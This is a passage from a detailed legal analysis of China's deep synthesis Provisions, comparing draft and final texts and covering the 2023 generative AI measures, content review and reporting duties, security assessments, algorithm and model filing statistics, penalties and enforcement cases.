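The Chinese text of the draft is clear that providers must prompt users to "inform and obtain" the separate consent of the person edited. The final text splits the phrase with a comma (依法告知被编辑的个人，并取得其单独同意), which allows a weak argument that the provider must obtain the consent. That reading is unlikely because the comma alone would create a major new duty, and the provider usually doesn't know who the edited person is.

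A company may still need consent under the Personal Information Protection Law, which Zhong Lun notes has its own consent requirement for those who process personal information. If a company's app uploads an image of a face to its servers and analyses it there, the company may itself be processing personal information, whatever Article 14 requires of the user.

Article 14 also covers only "editing" biometric information, while Article 15, on security assessments, covers tools that "generate or edit" it. The maker of a voice-cloning tool could argue that it generates new speech without editing anything. That argument would be risky, because the tool has to copy a real voice first. The 2026 draft on virtual humans would close the gap for those figures because, according to Chen, it forbids modelling a specific person's likeness or voice without that person's consent.

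### The 2023 generative AI measures

On 11 April 2023, three months after the Provisions took effect, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. Seven agencies signed the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which was published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

The timing was largely due to ChatGPT, which came out too late to influence the Provisions. Sheehan gives two reasons why CAC officials thought their new rules were insufficient. The rules were written with deepfakes in mind and suited general-purpose language models poorly. They also covered only services provided over the internet, which left out generative AI that runs offline.

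The texts support both explanations. Article 2 of the 2023 measures covers generative services offered to the public in mainland China and does not mention the internet. Article 7 sets rules for "pre-training" data, which includes the raw text that the 2022 definition arguably misses. Developers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. In its answers to the press, the CAC gave broader reasons. It cited a Politburo call to develop general AI while guarding against its risks, as well as problems such as false information, privacy violations and bias.

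The Provisions still apply alongside the new measures, which refer back to them on labelling and leave identity checks to existing law. Han Kun's comparison shows that the April draft of the measures repeated the Cybersecurity Law's identity rule and the final text removed it. A chatbot company's duty to verify its users therefore still comes from Article 9 of the Provisions and from the Cybersecurity Law.

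The measures have no category for technical supporters. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, "including through programmable interfaces" (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to a model that another company runs. A firm that counts as a supporter under the Provisions may therefore be a provider under the measures, responsible for the content its model generates, for labelling it and for handling complaints.

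This only partly undoes the 2022 split, because the measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun saw the exemption as a relief for developers and for businesses that use AI internally.

The legal status of the face-swap model's seller depends largely on how it delivers the product. If the app runs the model on its own servers, the seller offers no interface and most likely remains a supporter under the Provisions, not a provider under the measures. If the seller opens an interface to any developer who signs up, it looks much more like a provider serving the public.

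The rules are hardest to apply when a company sells an interface to a single app. The seller can argue that its only customer is a business. A regulator can answer that the public uses the model through the app, and that the definition mentions interfaces for exactly this situation. The regulator's argument was stronger under the April draft, which expressly covered those who used an interface to "support others" in generating content. The final measures dropped that phrase and added the exemption for services not offered to the public, so the seller has the slightly stronger argument under the final text.

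## Content control, security assessment, filing and penalties

The company that counts as the provider must also police what people make with its service. The final text bans fewer things by name than the draft, but requires providers to tell the authorities more about what they find.

### Prohibited content and false news

Draft Article 6 listed the information that nobody could make, copy, publish or spread with deep synthesis: incitement to subvert state power, threats to national security and social stability, pornography, false information, and material that infringes other people's reputation, likeness, privacy or intellectual property. Article 6 of the CAC's final text replaces this list with a general reference to information that "laws and administrative regulations" prohibit.

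This changes less than it seems to. The draft's list ended with "other content prohibited by laws and regulations", so its items were probably meant as examples of what was already illegal. The new wording is slightly narrower, since "laws and regulations" (法律法规) can include provincial and city regulations.

The deletion matters most for false information. Read literally, the draft banned all false information, including a prank picture sent to a friend. The final text bans providers and users from making or spreading false *news* (虚假新闻信息), much as the 2019 audiovisual rules had done. It does not define news, but the CAC's 2017 rules on online news services cover reports and commentary on public affairs and on sudden events in society. An invented earthquake report with AI footage would clearly count as false news, while a fake story about a celebrity break-up probably would not, though the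 celebrity could still sue.

A new sentence requires anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis to take it from an outlet on the CAC's list of approved sources, which had 1,358 entries in its October 2021 edition. A website can therefore repost a bulletin read by one of Xinhua's AI presenters, but not an independent blogger's AI-narrated report, even if the report is accurate.

The final text also drops "destroying social stability" from the list of banned activities and adds harm to the national interest, the "national image" (国家形象), the public interest and the economic order. Because the list ends with "other activities prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", satire that embarrasses China should breach Article 6 only if it also breaches some other law. This is a weak safeguard because the Cybersecurity Law already forbids using the internet to harm national "honour and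 interests".

### Reviewing what users type and make

Article 10 in both texts requires providers to review users' inputs as well as the results, by software or by hand. The duty extends to unpublished content, such as a prompt that someone types into a chatbot. Providers must also keep a database of features for recognising illegal and "undesirable" (不良) content, and act against the users responsible, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

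Under draft Article 10, a provider that found illegal or undesirable content could act against the user without reporting it. The final version requires the provider to keep records and report promptly to the CAC and other competent authorities. This adds little for illegal material that users publish, because the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to stop, record and report it since 2017. But the final version also covers unpublished material and content that is undesirable but not illegal. The CAC's 2020 rules on online content count sensational headlines, celebrity scandal and sexual innuendo as undesirable. Read literally, Article 10 would require a chatbot company to report every lewd prompt it noticed, because the Provisions set no minimum threshold for reporting.

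The rules on rumours changed less. Draft Article 17 already required providers to refute false information their users made and to report the details to the CAC and other departments. Final Article 11 adds a record-keeping requirement. It also drops the reference to users, so a provider may have to respond to false information it discovers elsewhere.

### The cost to online freedom

While the CAC was revising the draft, Hine and Floridi argued in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability* (2022) that it would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability, "with potential costs for online freedoms". They saw the draft as a sign that the Communist Party was ready to protect itself against the particular threats of new technologies.

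In its note on the draft, the CAC instead cited fraud, defamation and the need for a healthy online environment, and The Diplomat (2023) quotes nearly the same reasons for the final rules. The two accounts can both be true, since a review system that flags a scammer's cloned voice can also flag a joke about a leader. Article 4 in both versions calls for the "correct political direction".

Some of the final changes help to answer the criticism. The ban on false information now covers only false news, and companies that only provide technical support no longer have to review what users make. Article 4 now applies only to service providers, whereas the draft also required users to keep to the correct political direction. But the new reporting duty and the reposting rule strengthen the criticism, and they probably matter more to an ordinary user. A report shows the authorities what the user wrote,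 which is more serious than the minor annoyance of a blocked prompt.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) describes the general system as delegated. Companies monitor and remove content, and the CAC monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Final Articles 10 and 11 fit that description well. *AI-driven disinformation*, a 2025 paper on policy in several countries, calls the deep synthesis rules part of a "security-first, censorship-heavy model". A company that can be punished for missing something but not for blocking too much has an obvious reason to overblock.

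### Internal management systems

Article 7 of each text lists the management systems that a provider must set up. Both lists include user registration, algorithm review, data security and the protection of personal information.

| Only in the draft | Only in the final text |
|---|---|
| Information content management | Review of information before publication |
| Protection of minors | Science and technology ethics review |
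| Staff education and training | Measures against telecom and online fraud |
| | Emergency response |

Two documents from 2022 look like obvious sources for the additions. In March the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, telling organisations that do sensitive research in fields such as AI to set up ethics review committees. In September the legislature passed the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, which requires internet companies to have internal controls against fraud. The law took effect on 1 December, six days after the ministers signed the Provisions.

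Article 7 of the recommendation algorithm rules, which the CAC published in early January 2022, is a third possible source and fits better. It already listed ethics review, publication review, anti-fraud measures and emergency response, in much the same words. The drafters most likely matched the new rule to their previous one, and the March and September documents gave them further reason to. This is an inference from the wording, since the CAC has not explained the change.

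The deletions probably had little effect, because the list ends with "and other" systems and the Law on the Protection of Minors has a chapter on the internet. The State Council supplemented that chapter with detailed regulations, in force since January 2024.

### Two kinds of security assessment

Article 15 of the final text requires an assessment of particular tools, and Article 20 requires one for particular launches, so a single product can need both.

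Draft Article 11 required a security assessment for models and templates that could edit faces, voices and other biometric information, or "special objects and scenes" that might involve national security or the public interest. Final Article 15 also covers tools that generate such content, so a program that creates new faces now needs an assessment. It adds the national image and national interests to the sensitive subjects. Neither version defines the objects and scenes, but military bases probably count, and a national flag or a politician's office might too.

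The draft required providers to carry out the security assessment themselves. The final text lets them hire a professional body instead, and it extends the duty to technical supporters. Article 15 does not require anyone to submit the result, so a regulator might see it only during an inspection.

Article 20 is the same in both texts. A provider that launches a product, application or function with public opinion or mobilisation capacity must carry out a security assessment under existing state rules. Those rules, from 2018, require the provider to send its report to the local cyberspace office and the police.

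### Who has to file an algorithm

Draft Article 19 required providers to file their algorithms within ten working days of starting a service and, on its face, applied to every provider. Final Article 19 limits the duty to providers with public opinion or mobilisation capacity. This change may be smaller than it appears, because the draft required filing "according to" the recommendation algorithm rules, which already had that limit.

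In practice the test excludes few public services. Under the 2018 rules, anyone who runs a forum, chat group, public account, short-video service, livestream or mini-program, or adds such a function to another service, meets it. A catch-all covers other channels for public expression. The law firm Guantao advises companies to read the test broadly, since any service that gives information to the public may meet it. Guangzhou's city government goes further, saying in its filing guide that every company using recommendation algorithms must file, although the article it relies on has the narrower test.

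Technical supporters must file "by reference to" (参照) the rule for providers. This could mean all of them must file, or only those whose technology is used in a service able to shape public opinion. Han Kun takes the second view in a 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules. The final text also requires companies to update or cancel their filings when their circumstances change.

The company submits a signed undertaking, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text that the CAC will publish. The ten-day deadline still applies through the recommendation algorithm rules. Under those rules, the authorities must issue a filing number within 30 working days if the documents are complete. The process is therefore formally a registration, although newspapers often write that the CAC "approves" algorithms.

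### What the filing lists show

The CAC published its first list of deep synthesis algorithms in June 2023, and the lists soon became much longer. The figures below come from Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, a South China Morning Post report on the seventh list.

| Deep synthesis list | Algorithms added |
|---|---|
| June 2023 (first) | 41 |
| February 2024 (fourth) | 266 |
| April 2024 (fifth) | 394 |
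| June 2024 (sixth) | 492 |
| August 2024 (seventh) | 487 |

These five lists alone contain 1,680 algorithms. The seventh includes products from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as the American computer maker HP.

Generative AI is subject to separate procedures under the 2023 measures. A company that offers its own model to the public files it through the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the filing to the CAC. A company whose product calls a model that someone else has already filed only registers with the local office. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes model filing as government approval before release. That makes it stricter than algorithm filing, which can follow the launch.

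| Cumulative total | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The February totals appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, the June totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October totals in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registrations nearly doubled in eight months while filings rose by 56%, so growth increasingly comes from companies that build on other people's models. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one designed for human-like interaction.

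The two sets of figures cannot be added together because one covers algorithms and the other covers services, and the same chatbot may appear in both. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, and closed the old algorithm filing site.

### From fixed fines to other laws

Draft Article 22 set its own penalties for most breaches, including failures of content review, labelling and security assessment. If no law or administrative regulation covered the breach, the CAC could issue a warning, order a correction and suspend the business concerned until the company complied. If the company refused, or the case was serious, the CAC could stop it from updating its information and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. For breaches of the rules on prohibited content, identity checks, training data and filing, the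 draft referred to other legislation.

The final text sets no fines of its own. Article 22 requires all breaches by providers and technical supporters to be punished under "relevant laws and administrative regulations", more heavily if the consequences are serious. The police handle public order offences, and the courts handle crimes.

The draft set its maximum fine at the usual limit for a departmental rule. Where no higher legislation covers a breach, the Administrative Penalty Law lets such a rule create only warnings, public reprimands and limited fines, and a State Council notice of November 2021 caps those fines at 100,000 yuan in most cases. The CAC could therefore threaten large companies with higher fines only by relying on a law. That may be why it dropped the scale of fines, though it has not given a reason. The draft's business suspensions were also legally doubtful, because suspension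 is not among the penalties that a departmental rule can create.

The first paragraph of Article 22 in the final text mentions only providers and technical supporters, so it does not cover app stores that skip their checks or users who remove labels. The draft would have allowed fines for app stores. Some small duties, such as displaying a filing number, may have no matching penalty in any law. Failure to file, however, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the recommendation algorithm rules, which also cover generative algorithms.

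Under Article 21 of the final text, regulators that find a "relatively large" security risk can require a provider or technical supporter to suspend information updates, new account registrations or other services until it has removed the risk. The draft allowed suspension only in response to a breach. For a fast-growing app, a freeze on new users could easily cost more than 100,000 yuan.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

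Because the final text takes its penalties from other laws, they can rise without any change to the Provisions. They rose on 1 January 2026, when the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect. Regulators could previously fine a company that failed to stop banned information only if it refused to correct the problem or the case was serious, and the maximum was 500,000 yuan. They can now fine it immediately, and the maximum where the consequences are especially grave is 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the draft.

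The amendment also added AI to the law for the first time, in a clause that the law firm Merits & Tree lists among the main legal changes of October 2025. The clause promises state support for research and computing power, as well as better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it creates no new offence for deep synthesis companies. The larger fines give providers a much stronger reason to remove banned content than to keep their filings up to date.

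### Enforcement in practice

A company, Apple, carried out the first large removal of apps under the Provisions. On 31 July 2023 its app store took down nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to Han Kun, which does not name the store. Apple notified developers that deep synthesis technology needed permits to operate in China, including a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and told them to make sure they complied with the Provisions.

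The Provisions create no such licence, so Apple presumably meant the ordinary telecommunications permit. Final Article 13 requires app stores to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break state rules. Draft Article 16 was very similar. The 2023 generative AI measures would not take effect for another two weeks, so the Provisions were the most specific rule Apple could cite. Apple removed the apps without any regulator having published a decision against their developers.

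Regulators have also directly enforced the security assessment requirement. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* reports ten cases that the CAC publicised on 16 September 2025. One concerned a Zhejiang technology company and the assessment duty for deep synthesis. The Sichuan company that lost its mini-program a year later had also skipped its assessment.

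The CAC has sometimes relied on other legislation. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) does not list the Provisions among the rules behind the April 2026 penalties against three ByteDance products. This is predictable, because under final Article 22 a regulator that wants to impose a fine has to base it on another text anyway.

Many cases concern users. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration removed over 8’700 illegal items* records that in November 2025 the CAC dealt with more than 11,000 accounts in an investigation of AI impersonations of public figures in sales livestreams. The police handle other cases as public order offences. Merits & Tree lists two announcements from June 2026. The cyber police in Shanxi province publicised five cases of rumours made with AI, and the Ministry of Public Security reported penalties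 over a fake police interview generated to attract customers.
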